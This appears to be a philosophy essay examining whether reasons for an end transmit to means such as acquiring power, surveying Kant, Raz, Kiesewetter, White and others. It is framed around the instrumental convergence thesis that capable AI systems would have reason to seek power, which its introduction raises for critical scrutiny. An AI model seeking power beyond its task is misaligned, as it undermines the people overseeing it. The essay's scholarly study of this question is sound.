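# Do reasons for an end pass to power as a means? Transmission principles and instrumental convergence

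## Reasons, ends and means

A person who has a reason to avoid toothache usually has a reason to visit the dentist. The second reason comes from the first, and the person would not have it if the visit did nothing for the teeth. Philosophers call this "transmission" of a reason from an end (avoiding toothache) to a means (the visit), and a rule about when it happens is a transmission principle. Thomas Nagel stated the general idea in 1970, in a passage that Brunero (2024) quotes in *The Primacy of the Practical*. If thirst gives a reason to drink, Nagel wrote, it also gives a reason for whatever enables one to drink, because reasons "transmit their influence over the relation between ends and means". Philosophers rarely reject this idea, but they disagree about its details.

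The details of a transmission principle matter more for some means than for others. Dentists charge, so money would help a person avoid toothache. It would also help with a house, a holiday or a lawsuit. Does the reason to avoid toothache then give a reason to get rich? Power, meaning control over resources and over what other people do, raises the same question. It helps with many ends, but very few strictly require it.

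The question matters for artificial intelligence because some writers argue that almost any goal would give a capable AI system a reason to acquire power. This argument is part of the thesis of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. If reasons pass from ends to means only under narrow conditions, the argument may fail or support only a very weak reason to acquire power.

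### Reasons and their weight

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows Scanlon and uses the usual term, pro tanto reason, for a reason that other reasons can defeat. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has a reason to visit her mother, because she promised to, and a reason to stay at home, because it would be more restful. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her reason to stay at home. She still has that reason, but she should not act on it.

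The claim that someone has a reason to do something is much weaker than the claim that she ought to do it. A person could have a reason to seek power and far stronger reasons not to.

Reasons also differ in where they come from. Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, call a reason instrumental if it exists because the action is a means to something else that there is reason to do. The reason to see the dentist is an example. All other reasons are final. Their candidates for fairly uncontroversial final reasons are the reasons to avoid pain and to keep a promise.

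### What counts as a means

Although money itself is a means in everyday speech, means in this debate are things people do, namely actions, choices and intentions, which may make use of tools and resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the word in this sense. "Power is a means" must therefore be shorthand for something like "acquiring power is a means" or "using power is a means", and these are different claims. For example, a mayor may have good reason to use the powers of her office but no reason to extend them.

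Means can serve an end in different ways. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on, while playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a condition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. Acquiring power mostly resembles the last two, because it puts a person in a position to act or stops others from interfering.

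The most important distinction is between necessary, sufficient and merely helpful means. A necessary means is an action without which the agent cannot achieve the end. Kieran Setiya's more exact definition, which Brunero reports, requires that there is something the agent could do that is a means to the end, and that everything she could do that is a means to it involves this action. A sufficient means secures the end. Someone who has to get to Alaska may be able to fly or go by ship, and either would be sufficient, but neither is necessary. A merely helpful means contributes to the end, or on some accounts just makes it more likely, but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

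An action can be necessary for an end but far from sufficient. Buying a ticket may be the only way into an exhibition, but a person can buy one and then stay at home. Power is seldom necessary and seldom sufficient on its own, so for most ends it is merely a helpful means.

### What a transmission principle has to settle

Transmission principles differ on which means a reason passes to. Kiesewetter and Gertken describe as widely accepted the principle that a reason to do something gives a reason to take any necessary means to it. They contrast it with Liberal Transmission, under which a final reason to do something gives a reason for every action that is a means to doing it. The difference matters greatly for money and power. Under the first principle, a reason to avoid toothache gives a reason to get money only if the patient cannot avoid toothache without it. Under Liberal Transmission,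 it gives a reason for any way of getting money that would help to pay the dentist, including robbery.

A further question is which ends pass reasons on. Suppose you have a final reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present is a means to that. One means to buying the present is to steal the money from him, and one means to stealing it is to kill him. If each instrumental reason could generate the next, your reason to make him happy would give you a reason to kill him. Kiesewetter and Gertken avoid this result by letting only final reasons transmit. Killing your friend is not a means to making him happy, so no reason to kill him arises. The restriction also matters for power, since people seek money to gain influence and influence to gain money. Under this rule, each step has to serve the final end itself, not just the previous step.

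A transmission principle does not determine which ends a person has reason to pursue, so the same principle is compatible with both desire-based and value-based theories of reasons. On desire-based theories, those ends depend on what the person most wants for its own sake. On value-based theories, they depend on what is worth achieving. A madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war therefore has a reason to press the button on a desire-based theory, but presumably has none on a value-based theory.

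Finally, transmission principles differ on how strong the transmitted reason is. On Mark Schroeder's principle, which Brunero compares with several rivals, the reason to take a necessary means is as strong as the reason for the end. In Niko Kolodny's version, its strength depends on both the reason for the end and how likely the action is to help bring about the end. Weaker principles imply only that there is some reason to take the means, without specifying its strength. Under such a principle, everyone could have a reason to seek power, but one so weak that the slightest reason against doing so would outweigh it.

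### Reasons, coherence and prediction

Suppose a woman intends to become mayor and believes that she cannot do so without raising a campaign fund. Three claims about her are easy to confuse. The first is that she has a reason to raise the fund, which depends on whether there is any reason for her to be mayor and whether the money would really help. The second is that she would be incoherent if she kept her intention and her belief but did not intend to raise the money, which depends only on how her attitudes fit together. The third is a prediction that she will raise it, which is a claim about her psychology and circumstances.

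Each can hold without the others. A person who pours petrol into her tonic water because she thinks the petrol is gin is coherent, but on an objective view of reasons she has no reason to drink the mixture. The philosopher John Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only escape, yet sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. The man is incoherent, although he has no false beliefs and has strong reason to jump.

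The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts. In its example, a corrupt finance minister brings in a sugar tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. There may be an excellent reason for the tax, such as children's health, but it is not why she acted. Whether anything counts in favour of an act is therefore a separate question from whether an agent will probably do it, and answering one does not settle the other.

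On the usual account, a person violates the coherence requirement only if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends the means, and does not intend the means. The traveller who declines to fly to Alaska because the boat is cheaper is therefore coherent. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that this will hurt is also coherent if she does not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she does. She does have to intend to use her instruments. Some philosophers think that this focus on necessary means is too narrow. But if the usual account is right, a person who believes that power would help her, but does not believe that she needs it, can decline to seek it without incoherence.

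### Kant's hypothetical imperative

These discussions usually start from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes categorical imperatives, which command an action as necessary in itself, from hypothetical ones, which command it as a means to something that one wants. "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" is hypothetical because it does not apply to anyone whose ends the test would not serve. Kant thought such commands rest on a general principle that whoever wills an end also wills the "indispensably necessary" means to it that are in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him.

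By "wills" Kant meant something closer to intending than to wishing. A person can coherently want an expensive car and refuse the kind of job that would pay for it. Kant's qualification about reason's influence allows for people who will an end but fail to will the means. As a principle of coherence, however, his principle needs one correction, which Christine Korsgaard supplied. It should concern the means that a person believes necessary, because nobody is incoherent for neglecting a means she has never heard of.

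Kant's principle covers bad ends as well as good ones. A doctor who will not take the steps he thinks necessary to cure a patient fails in the same way as a poisoner who will not take the steps he thinks necessary to kill a victim. This raises an awkward question about what reason demands of the poisoner.

### Wide and narrow scope

The answer depends on how much of the principle falls under the word "ought". Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, compares three formulations, using someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line to do it:

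- Narrow scope, with "ought": if you intend an end and think a means necessary for it, then you ought to intend the means.
- Narrow scope, with "a reason": under the same conditions, you have a reason to intend the means.
- Wide scope: you ought to see to it that, if you intend the end and think the means necessary, you intend the means.

The first version goes wrong if the person should not be at the fair at all, since it still implies that she ought to intend to stand in line. The second version is more plausible but too weak. People often fail to do things they have some reason to do, and usually nothing is wrong with that, but something is definitely wrong with a person who intends to ride and will not stand in line. The wide-scope version rules out the combination of attitudes and leaves open how to escape it. She can join the line, give up the ride, or stop believing that the line is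 necessary.

The difference is starker when the end is power. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the first narrow reading, he ought to intend the killing. On the wide reading, he can satisfy the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power.

Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, illustrates the logic with an example. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But if the cat is on the mat, it does not follow that something is necessarily on the mat, because "necessarily" governs the whole conditional. Similarly, if an "ought" or a "reason" governs the whole conditional "if a person intends the end, they take the means", it does not follow from their intending the end that they ought, or have a reason, to take the means.

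Joseph Raz objected that the wide-scope requirement still gives a reason to take the means. The requirement amounts to a reason to either drop the end or take the means, and Raz held that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each (though not both). Rippon replies that this step rests on a form of Liberal Transmission, which he rejects. The dispute over coherence therefore depends in part on which transmission principle is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes another objection to the wide-scope reading, from symmetry. The requirement treats the ways out of incoherence alike, yet giving up a well-founded belief about the means just to restore coherence looks like wishful thinking. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, doubts that coherence supplies reasons at all, because he has found no satisfactory argument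 that a requirement of rationality gives anyone a reason to comply with it.

### The bootstrapping problem

The problem with the narrow readings is that they allow what philosophers call bootstrapping, in which someone creates a reason for himself merely by adopting an end. Rippon imagines someone who has no reason to drink a glass of petrol but forms the intention of filling his stomach with any liquid. If intentions gave reasons for means, he would now have a reason to drink it. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, describes a man who decides, for no good reason, to rotate his square bathroom tiles by ninety degrees. If the decision gave him a reason to take the necessary steps, he would have a reason to tear up the tiles, turn them and fix them down again. Since those steps together are the end, he would have given himself a reason to do something pointless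 merely by deciding to do it.

Some philosophers accept that such reasons exist but consider them extremely weak. White has a further argument that does not depend on intuitions about tiles. Deliberation is supposed to settle which end to adopt, and whether an end is worth adopting depends partly on what pursuing it will involve. If adopting the end changed the reasons for and against the steps toward it, it would also change the case for the end, and the decision to adopt it would help justify itself.

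Transmission principles avoid this by starting from whatever reasons there are for the end. A parent who ought to see that her child gets an education ought normally to enrol the child in school, whether or not she intends to. Someone determined to ruin an innocent man's reputation does not thereby gain a reason to spread rumours about him. On this approach, we can't infer that an agent has a reason to take the means to a goal just from the fact that she has the goal. We must also assume either that there is reason to pursue the goal or, as on a desire-based theory, that wanting it is enough.

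White thinks that a pure version of the approach also fails. In his example, he has one free afternoon and good reason either to visit a friend north of the river or to see an exhibition south of it. He must cross the river to visit the friend. But if he has chosen the exhibition, crossing would waste time, and it seems odd to say that he has a reason to do it. Kolodny and others answer that intentions matter as evidence. On their view, since he does not intend to visit the friend, crossing is unlikely to lead to a visit, so he has little or no reason to cross.

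White replies that the predictive view still allows bootstrapping. Suppose that two incompatible ends each require three steps, and that the second end is much better. A person who settles on the worse end can expect to complete its three steps and not the others. On the predictive view, just because of her choice, she now has a reason to take the first step towards the worse end and no reason to take the first step towards the better one. White's own solution is that an instrumental reason is a reason to take the means for the sake of the end, not a reason for the act by itself. On that view, someone with good reason to found a hospital would have a reason to raise money in order to found it, but no separate reason to have more money.

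## Reasons to take necessary means

If you have a reason to see your doctor, and you cannot see her without taking a day off work, you seem to have a reason to take the day off. This is an instance of the widely accepted principle that reasons pass to necessary means, which Kiesewetter and Gertken call Necessary Means Transmission. In *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, Kiesewetter (2018) defends the parallel principle that a person who ought to do something also ought to take any necessary means to it.

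The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality distinguishes two versions of the rule that reasons for an end pass to the means: a strong version, on which the reason for the means is as strong as the reason for the end, and a weak version, on which it may be slight. *Normative Transmission and Necessary Means* (Green Werkmäster 2019) assesses both versions and the corresponding rule for "ought", and argues that reasons pass to necessary means.

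### Why so many philosophers accept it

Michael Bratman, T. M. Scanlon, Mark Schroeder and Kieran Setiya have all proposed principles of this kind. One attraction of these principles is that a necessary means has no alternatives. The traveller to Alaska can decline to fly because the ship is cheaper, but she could not give that reason if there were no ship. A necessary means also cannot be superfluous, since the end does not come about without it.

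The principle can also be applied repeatedly without problems. If seeing the doctor requires a day off, and a day off requires the manager's signature, then seeing the doctor requires the signature. Every link in the chain serves the original end. So, unlike Liberal Transmission, the principle does not need to be restricted to final reasons to avoid giving you a reason to kill the friend you wanted to make happy.

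The "ought" version also has the advantage of accounting for the drawbacks of the means. Suppose you can't see the doctor without taking a day off and losing a day's pay. The lost pay then counts against seeing her. If you ought to see her anyway, the case for going must outweigh the loss, so the loss can't be a decisive objection to taking the day off.

In an example from the encyclopedia, an old don resists every change to his college's policy, and changes need unanimous approval, so the only way to improve the policy is to kill him. The rule for reasons implies that anyone with a reason to improve the policy has a reason to kill the don. Some philosophers reject this implication. Others say that the reason exists, but that the reasons against killing him are so much stronger that it would be odd to mention it. The "ought" version of the rule avoids the problem. Because improving the policy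 would require murder, it is false that anyone ought to improve it, so no duty to kill the don follows.

### The patient who would stay at home

The main objection to the principle comes from a different kind of case, which Kiesewetter takes from John Broome. You ought to see your doctor, and to do that you must take a day off work. But if you took the day off, you would stay at home, feeling anxious and getting no work done, even though you could go to the doctor. Since you won't see the doctor either way, it would be better to go to work. Ought you still to take the day off?

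Actualists and possibilists disagree about this. Actualists hold that what you ought to do can depend on what you actually will do, or are likely to do. Since you would waste the day off, most actualists conclude that you ought not to take it. Possibilists hold that what you ought to do depends only on what you can do. You can take the day off and go to the doctor, so you ought to do both, even though you are reluctant.

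Actualists rarely conclude that you have no duty to see the doctor, because people could then escape their duties just by being unwilling to carry them out. Holly Goldman once accepted this consequence, but it later led her to give up actualism. Most actualists therefore hold that you ought to see the doctor and that you ought not to take the day off, although you can't see the doctor without taking the day off. They can soften this a little by adding that if you did take the day off and go, it would no longer be true that you ought not to have taken it, and you would have done nothing wrong.

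The actualist view also conflicts with a simple rule of logic for "ought", that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* traces the debate to work by Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda. Castañeda assumed this rule in 1968 when he argued that utilitarianism is formally incoherent. Actualists have to reject the rule. They can agree that you ought to both take the day off and see the doctor, but they deny that you ought to take the day off.

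The same question arises when the means is power. Suppose a politician ought to secure clean water for her region and can do it only by becoming a minister. But if she became one, she would neglect the water supply and spend her time rewarding her friends. A possibilist has to say that she ought to seek the office, while an actualist can say that she ought not to.

### Kiesewetter's reply and White's criticism

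Kiesewetter first answered the objection in *Instrumental Normativity* (2015). He accepted that there is something right about going to work if you are not going to see the doctor, but he denied that you therefore ought to go to work. He argued that actualists mistakenly read the conditional with a narrow scope, so that if you won't see the doctor, then you ought not to take the day off. Together with the fact that you won't see the doctor, this reading implies a duty not to take the day off.

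Kiesewetter applies the "ought" to the whole conditional: you ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. You can meet this requirement by seeing the doctor or by going to work. You break it only if you take the day off and don't see the doctor. The requirement explains why going to work is better than staying at home, but it doesn't imply a duty to go to work.

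Stephen White objected in *Transmission Failures* (2017) that this requirement is trivial. If you see the doctor, you make it true that "if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off", because the first half is then false. The duty to see the doctor is therefore enough to establish the requirement, which would hold even if an idle day off were delightful. So the requirement doesn't explain why it matters that an idle day off is pointless and unpleasant, which is what needed explaining.

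One of Kiesewetter's (2018) answers is that White's inference relies on a disputed rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it logically implies. This rule leads to Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post the letter or burn it." Many philosophers think this inference is invalid, and possibilists can agree with them.

The disputed rule also causes trouble for White himself. Taking the day off and seeing the doctor logically implies taking the day off. So by the rule, if you ought to do both, you ought to take the day off, which actualists deny. White could instead adopt the weaker rule that if you ought to do one thing, you ought to do that thing or another. Kiesewetter credits Broome with observing that the weaker rule gives the same result if logically equivalent descriptions can replace each other after "ought".

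Kiesewetter also questions the phrase "make sure". To make sure that a conditional is true, you may have to act for the reasons that specifically support it, such as the misery of an idle day off. Doing something that happens to make it true may not be enough.

His final answer concedes White's logic and seems the best of them. Even if the requirement follows trivially from the duty to see the doctor, the badness of an idle day off can explain how much the requirement matters. Skipping the doctor and wasting a day is worse than just skipping the doctor, so it is more important to avoid the worse failure, and going to work avoids it. Going to work breaks the duty to take the day off, but you had that duty only because of the duty to see the doctor. Since you are breaking the duty to see the doctor anyway, also breaking the duty to take the day off presumably makes things no worse.

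If this is right, the doctor case does not refute the principle. Possibilists and actualists can agree about which outcomes are better, and disagree only about whether to express this ranking as a duty to go to work. Possibilists still have to accept that the politician ought to seek the office that she would abuse, but they can add that she has an even more important duty not to seek it and then abuse it.

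### An argument from conflicting duties

Kiesewetter also gives a positive argument for the "ought" version. It starts from a principle he calls joint satisfiability: if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you can do both. If this is true, actualists are wrong to say that you ought to see the doctor and ought not to take the day off.

His case for joint satisfiability relies on an idea about rationality, that it is irrational to believe that you ought to do something and yet not intend to do it. The argument goes like this:

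1. Believing the truth about what you can do and ought to do never makes you practically irrational.
2. If you believe that you ought to do one thing, that you ought to do another, and that you can't do both, these beliefs make you practically irrational. Either you fail to intend something you think you ought to do, or you have intentions that you know to be incompatible.
3. So it is never true that you ought to do each of two things and can't do both. If it were, believing the truth would make you irrational.

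White replies that the patient in Broome's example is already irrational, because she thinks that she should see the doctor but does not intend to. If she then concludes that she shouldn't take the day off, this belief is a response to her irrationality, not the cause of it. Kiesewetter answers that the example does not depend on weakness of will. Even if the patient did not believe that she ought to see the doctor, actualists would still tell her to go to work. He also argues that a belief can be a response to one mistake and the cause of another. The patient's first mistake is not intending to see the doctor. Once she believes that she ought to see the doctor and ought not to take the day off, she must make a second mistake, either by ignoring one of these duties or by forming inconsistent intentions.

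An actualist might reply that she can decide to see the doctor, at which point the duty to go to work disappears and so should her belief in it. But until she changes her mind, both beliefs are true on the actualist view, and she can't rationally hold both. A better reply is to question whether Kiesewetter's argument covers every use of "ought". Kiesewetter claims only that it holds for the "ought" with which people conclude their deliberation about what to do. An employer who knows how the patient will spend a day off, and is wondering whether to approve it, is asking a different question. Some philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of moral "ought", one for each view.

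Joint satisfiability alone does not establish the transmission principle. It rules out a duty not to take the day off, but leaves open that taking it is optional. Kiesewetter argues for the transmission principle by explaining why joint satisfiability is true. On his explanation, a reason to do something is also an equally strong reason against doing anything incompatible with it. Suppose Radiohead and Portishead are playing on the same evening. Your reason to see Radiohead counts against seeing Portishead, and vice versa, so the balance of reasons can't favour both. Failing to take a necessary means is always incompatible with achieving the end. So every reason to see the doctor is an equally strong reason against not taking the day off, which is to say a reason to take it.

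White found a problem with this explanation. Suppose there are four equally good ways to achieve some end, each sufficient by itself. You can combine the first three in any way, but you can't combine the fourth with any of them. On Kiesewetter's rule, the reasons for the first three all count against the fourth, while only the reason for the fourth counts against each of the others. The rule therefore implies that you should avoid the fourth way, although it is just as good.

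Kiesewetter agrees that this would be absurd, but he thinks White has counted one reason three times. If Anthony needs Bea's help to put up a bookshelf, Bea has a reason to put off her grocery shopping. The fact that someone needs her help is also a reason to put it off. But describing her reason in two ways does not make it stronger. In the same way, the three reasons against the fourth option all come from the single reason for the end, so they can't be added together.

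This answer does not solve a related problem. Suppose Talking Heads are playing a reunion concert and two counters sell tickets. Buying your ticket at one counter is incompatible with buying it at the other, but that is no reason against using either. Kiesewetter therefore restricts his rule to what he calls non-optional reasons, meaning that failing to comply with them always involves some loss. Your reason to see the concert is non-optional, but any reason to use the left-hand counter is optional, because you lose nothing by using the right-hand one.

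The revised argument also assumes that what a person ought to do depends only on non-optional reasons. Kiesewetter presents this assumption as plausible but does not try to prove it. It fits the example, since nobody would say that you ought to use the left-hand counter. The argument makes the "ought" version attractive, but a critic who finds another explanation of joint satisfiability could accept joint satisfiability and still reject transmission.

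### How strong is the reason for a necessary means?

On Kiesewetter's explanation, the reason for an end counts with full strength against omitting a necessary means, so the reason to take that means is as strong as the reason for the end. This holds no matter how much remains to be done afterwards or how likely the person is to do it.

The standard counterexample comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate has been asked to review a book and ought to do it, which requires first accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that she will very probably write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Procrastinate plausibly has less reason to accept than Dispatch does.

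Suppose reasons had numerical strengths. Dispatch and Procrastinate each have a reason of strength 10 to review the book, and the trouble caused by accepting gives each a reason of strength 3 to decline. If the full strength passes to the means, both have a reason of strength 10 to accept, and both should. On Niko Kolodny's view, the chance of success matters too, and the simplest way to include it is to multiply the strength of the reason by that chance. If Dispatch has a 90 per cent chance of writing the review, her reason to accept has strength 9, and she should accept. If Procrastinate has a 5 per cent chance, his has strength 0.5, and he should decline.

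White also rejects full inheritance, using a different example. A doctor can treat only one of two patients. She has more reason to treat the first, who needs help more urgently, but she isn't going to. On Kiesewetter's rule, her strong reason to treat the first patient is an equally strong reason not to treat the second. So if she treats neither, it seems she could justify neglecting the second patient by pointing to the first patient's needs, which would be outrageous.

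Kiesewetter answers that although the doctor has a decisive reason not to treat the second patient, she can't be neglecting him for that reason. To act for an instrumental reason, a person must intend the end it serves, and nobody can intend to do something she knows she won't do.

This reply works for a doctor who knows that she won't treat the first patient. It is less convincing for one who thinks she has a small chance of doing so. She might sincerely intend to help the first patient, leave the second because of that intention, and very probably help nobody. Kiesewetter could correctly say that she ought to have followed through. But it is hard to believe that her low odds of doing so were irrelevant to whether she should have left the second patient.

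White rejects Kiesewetter's principle but does not side with Kolodny. White's bootstrapping objection to the predictive view assumes that reasons to take necessary means should generally be as strong or as weak as the reasons for the end, and this assumption favours Kiesewetter over Kolodny.

Much seems to depend on why the means is likely to fail. Procrastinate's chance of success is low only because of what he himself will choose to do, so it is reasonable to tell him that he can't cite his own laziness as a reason to decline. But in a lottery, someone might have a very strong reason to want the prize, and buying a ticket is a necessary means to winning it, yet nobody thinks there is an equally strong reason to buy a ticket. Defenders of full inheritance can say that a full-strength reason doesn't pass to the means when the end, like winning a lottery, isn't something a person can do at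 will. Kiesewetter suggests that a person has a duty to do something only if she has control over whether she does it.

That answer makes full inheritance more plausible but less useful, because it covers only ends that a person can bring about by her own choices once she has taken the necessary step. Other ends also depend on luck or on other people's cooperation, as the politician's water supply would even if she were entirely honest. For those ends, a necessary means may well inherit much less than the full weight of the reason for the end.

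### Ends with more than one route

Even the strongest version of the principle does not cover most of what people do for the sake of their ends. Kiesewetter and Gertken point out that there are very often several ways to do what one has final reason to do, none of which is necessary. If the Talking Heads fan can get in only by buying a ticket, the principle gives her a reason to buy one, and perhaps an equally strong reason to buy it at one counter or the other. But it gives her no reason to go to the left-hand counter and none to go to the right-hand one.

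A small change in circumstances can also remove a reason entirely. Suppose the fan has no money and can get a ticket only by earning some. She then has a reason to earn money, and on the strong version it is as strong as her reason to see the band. If a friend offers her a spare ticket, earning money is no longer necessary, so the principle no longer gives her a reason to do it, even if the friend lives far away and earning the money would be easier.

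If a person could achieve her end without power, however slowly or awkwardly, Necessary Means Transmission gives her no reason to acquire it. Anyone who thinks she still has a reason, because power would make the end easier to achieve or more likely, needs a principle that also covers unnecessary means.

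## Reasons to take sufficient or merely helpful means

Suppose you have good reason to be in Oxford by noon. You could drive, take the train, take the bus or ask a friend for a lift. None of these is necessary, so Necessary Means Transmission gives you no reason to buy a train ticket. Yet something seems to count in favour of buying a ticket to Oxford that doesn't count in favour of buying one to Cardiff. Several philosophers have tried to explain this with principles on which reasons also pass to means that aren't necessary.

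### Three broader principles

The Oxford example comes from Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). A facilitating step, in his terms, is anything that helps put a person in a position to do what she has reason to do. It can be a means in the strict sense, such as buying a ticket, or just a precondition, such as getting out of her chair. A plan is an ordered series of these steps. His facilitative principle is that when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the possible plans that would facilitate it. So you have reason to go by train, by bus or by car, but no reason to do more than one of these. This holds whether or not you intend to go to Oxford.

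Raz limits the principle to undefeated reasons, meaning reasons that no competing reason outweighs or otherwise defeats. Suppose you can see only one of three films today, and all three are worth seeing. A and B are equally good choices, and both are better than C. On Raz's view, your reasons to see A and B each give you a reason to buy a ticket. You also have a reason to see C, but it doesn't give you a reason to buy a ticket.

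A plan also has to be feasible, with a reasonable chance of working. If your grandmother lives on Easter Island and the airlines are on strike, you have a reason to visit her today but no reason to buy a plane ticket. Raz goes further, suggesting in a footnote that if you certainly won't do something, you have no reason to facilitate it, even if you could do it. On this view, a patient certain to waste her day off would have no reason to take it, which Kiesewetter denies.

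Raz's principle supports whole plans more firmly than the steps in them. He thinks you have a reason to take a step only if you have adopted the plan and are pursuing it. He admits that this condition is hard to specify. The film example is some evidence against it, since you seem to have a reason to buy either ticket before choosing between them. The condition would matter a good deal for money and power, which are useful steps in many plans that a person has not adopted.

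One of Raz's arguments for the principle concerns Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, and Raz thinks it would make no sense to deny that she has a reason to buy food. This case supports less than he needs, because buying food is more or less necessary for feeding a child. But he extends the argument to things that Annabel is permitted to leave undone. She has a reason to read Conrad's *Lord Jim*, even if she would do nothing wrong by reading Hardy instead, so Raz thinks she has a reason to take steps that would make reading Conrad possible.

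Way's simpler principle is that if you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to perform any action that is a sufficient means to it. A sufficient means here is one that causes or constitutes the end, as jogging constitutes exercise. Way does not require the original reason to be undefeated, so you could have a reason to do whatever would ensure that you see film C. But his principle doesn't cover buying the ticket, which would let you in without ensuring that you went. In a later version, which Kiesewetter and Gertken quote, Way drops this limit and counts the fact that an action facilitates something worth doing as a reason to perform that action.

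Liberal Transmission is the broadest of the three. Any final reason passes to any means, even if other reasons defeat the final reason or the means is not sufficient. It therefore gives you a reason to buy a ticket for film C if your reason to see the film is final. Kiesewetter and Gertken count as a means anything a person can intentionally do, or leave undone, that will help bring about what she has reason to do. They don't take a position on whether "help" means making the end more likely. The transmitted reason lapses once she has done what she had final reason to do, so she has no reason to buy a ticket for a film she has already seen, unless she has reason to see it again. The name comes from Rippon, who used it for the slightly different principle that if you can bring something about in either of two ways, a reason to bring it about gives you a reason to do each, but not a reason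 to do both.

### "Any one" or "each one"

Raz's phrase "any one" is ambiguous. It could mean that you have a reason to carry out some plan or other, or that you have a reason to carry out each plan. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, took Raz to mean the weaker claim, because he thought the stronger one plainly false. Suppose you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and a tasty lunch is available. Eating it would keep you from feeling hungry, and so would killing yourself. On the stronger reading, you therefore have a reason to kill yourself. Broome thinks you have none. Even if your reason to stay alive were very slight, the fact that death would prevent hunger would not count against it at all.

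Raz answered in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005) that he had meant the stronger claim and that it was true. He argued that strong reasons against an action don't show that there is no reason for it, and neither does having a better way to achieve the same thing. He points out that similar cases, such as killing an aunt to get the bus fare home, would remain even if we said that death is not a way of not feeling hungry, since only a living person can be free of hunger in the relevant sense.

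Raz also changes the example. Suppose your only reason to stay alive is that you could water a beautiful flower this evening, and the flower will die within two days anyway. He asks whether it is still clear that you have no reason to kill yourself to avoid feeling hungry. It is less clear than before. But if you can still have lunch, you can eat it and then water the flower, and it remains hard to see what would count in favor of killing yourself.

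### Too many reasons

Kiesewetter and Gertken call this the Too Many Reasons problem. Rippon observes that you may have a reason to tell a joke at dinner but no reason to tell a racist one. Similarly, you may have a reason to go to a party and have a drink, but no reason to go to the party and drink petrol.

A defender of Liberal Transmission might reply that reasons to tell jokes are not final reasons, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Kiesewetter and Gertken therefore give two cases that involve final reasons. In the first, you have promised a friend a surprise on his birthday, and you could keep the promise by cutting off your hand and giving it to him. In the second, you are the president of a powerful country and have a mild headache, which you could end by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile whose explosion would instantly kill you and hundreds of thousands of others.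 Liberal Transmission implies that you have reasons to cut off your hand and to launch the missile. Narrower principles, like Raz's and Way's, have the same problem, since the final reason in each case is undefeated and the means is sufficient.

One response is to redescribe the final reason. Perhaps you only have a reason to avoid pain in ways that don't place needless burdens on yourself or others. Launching a missile would not be a means to that. Kiesewetter and Gertken accept that this may be right in particular cases but doubt that it works in general. Liberal Transmission also covers means that are wasteful or almost useless, so every final reason would need a clause excluding all such means. They find this artificial, and it conflicts with the ordinary thought that we simply have a reason to avoid pain or keep a promise.

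The more common response is to accept that these reasons exist and explain why it sounds wrong to say so. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, gives the standard explanation. People talk about reasons mainly to decide what to do, so if someone tells you there is a reason to do something, you will assume it is weighty enough to be worth considering. If God listed all the pros and cons of an action, though, the list might be infinitely long, and only the top would be worth your attention. A claim about a reason far down the list will sound false even if it is true. It will sound worse still if the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, because very weak reasons are so common that there would be little point in reporting that one exists, and you will suppose the speaker has a better one in mind.

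Schroeder tests this explanation by claiming that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds obviously false. The claim sounds slightly less insane once he gives the reason, which is that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. He then adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you should not even deliberate about eating your car. He thinks the claim now sounds somewhat more reasonable, as his explanation predicts. Schroeder was defending a different principle, on which having an end gives you at least some reason to take the necessary means to it, and he took no side on Raz's. But his explanation would also help Raz, who appeals to it in his reply to Broome.

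Kiesewetter and Gertken have two objections. First, it often sounds natural to mention a massively outweighed reason. If you can save either a thousand valuable paintings or one other valuable painting, your reasons to save the thousand are far stronger, but it isn't odd to say that you also have a reason to save the one. Second, a speaker can cancel the misleading suggestion that the reason is strong enough to matter in practice. We can say at the start that we don't mean "a reason" in that sense, and then ask whether a mild headache gives the president a reason to launch a missile. Kiesewetter and Gertken still find it highly counterintuitive that it does, and they see no reason to distrust this intuition once the supposed source of error is gone.

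This second objection seems stronger, though it isn't decisive. Schroeder reports that the oddity shrinks when he cancels the suggestion in his example, while Kiesewetter and Gertken report that most of it remains when they cancel the suggestion in theirs. Each report fits that side's explanation, and each relies on that side's own reactions. Kiesewetter and Gertken claim only to have shown that Liberal Transmission has a considerable disadvantage, not to have refuted it.

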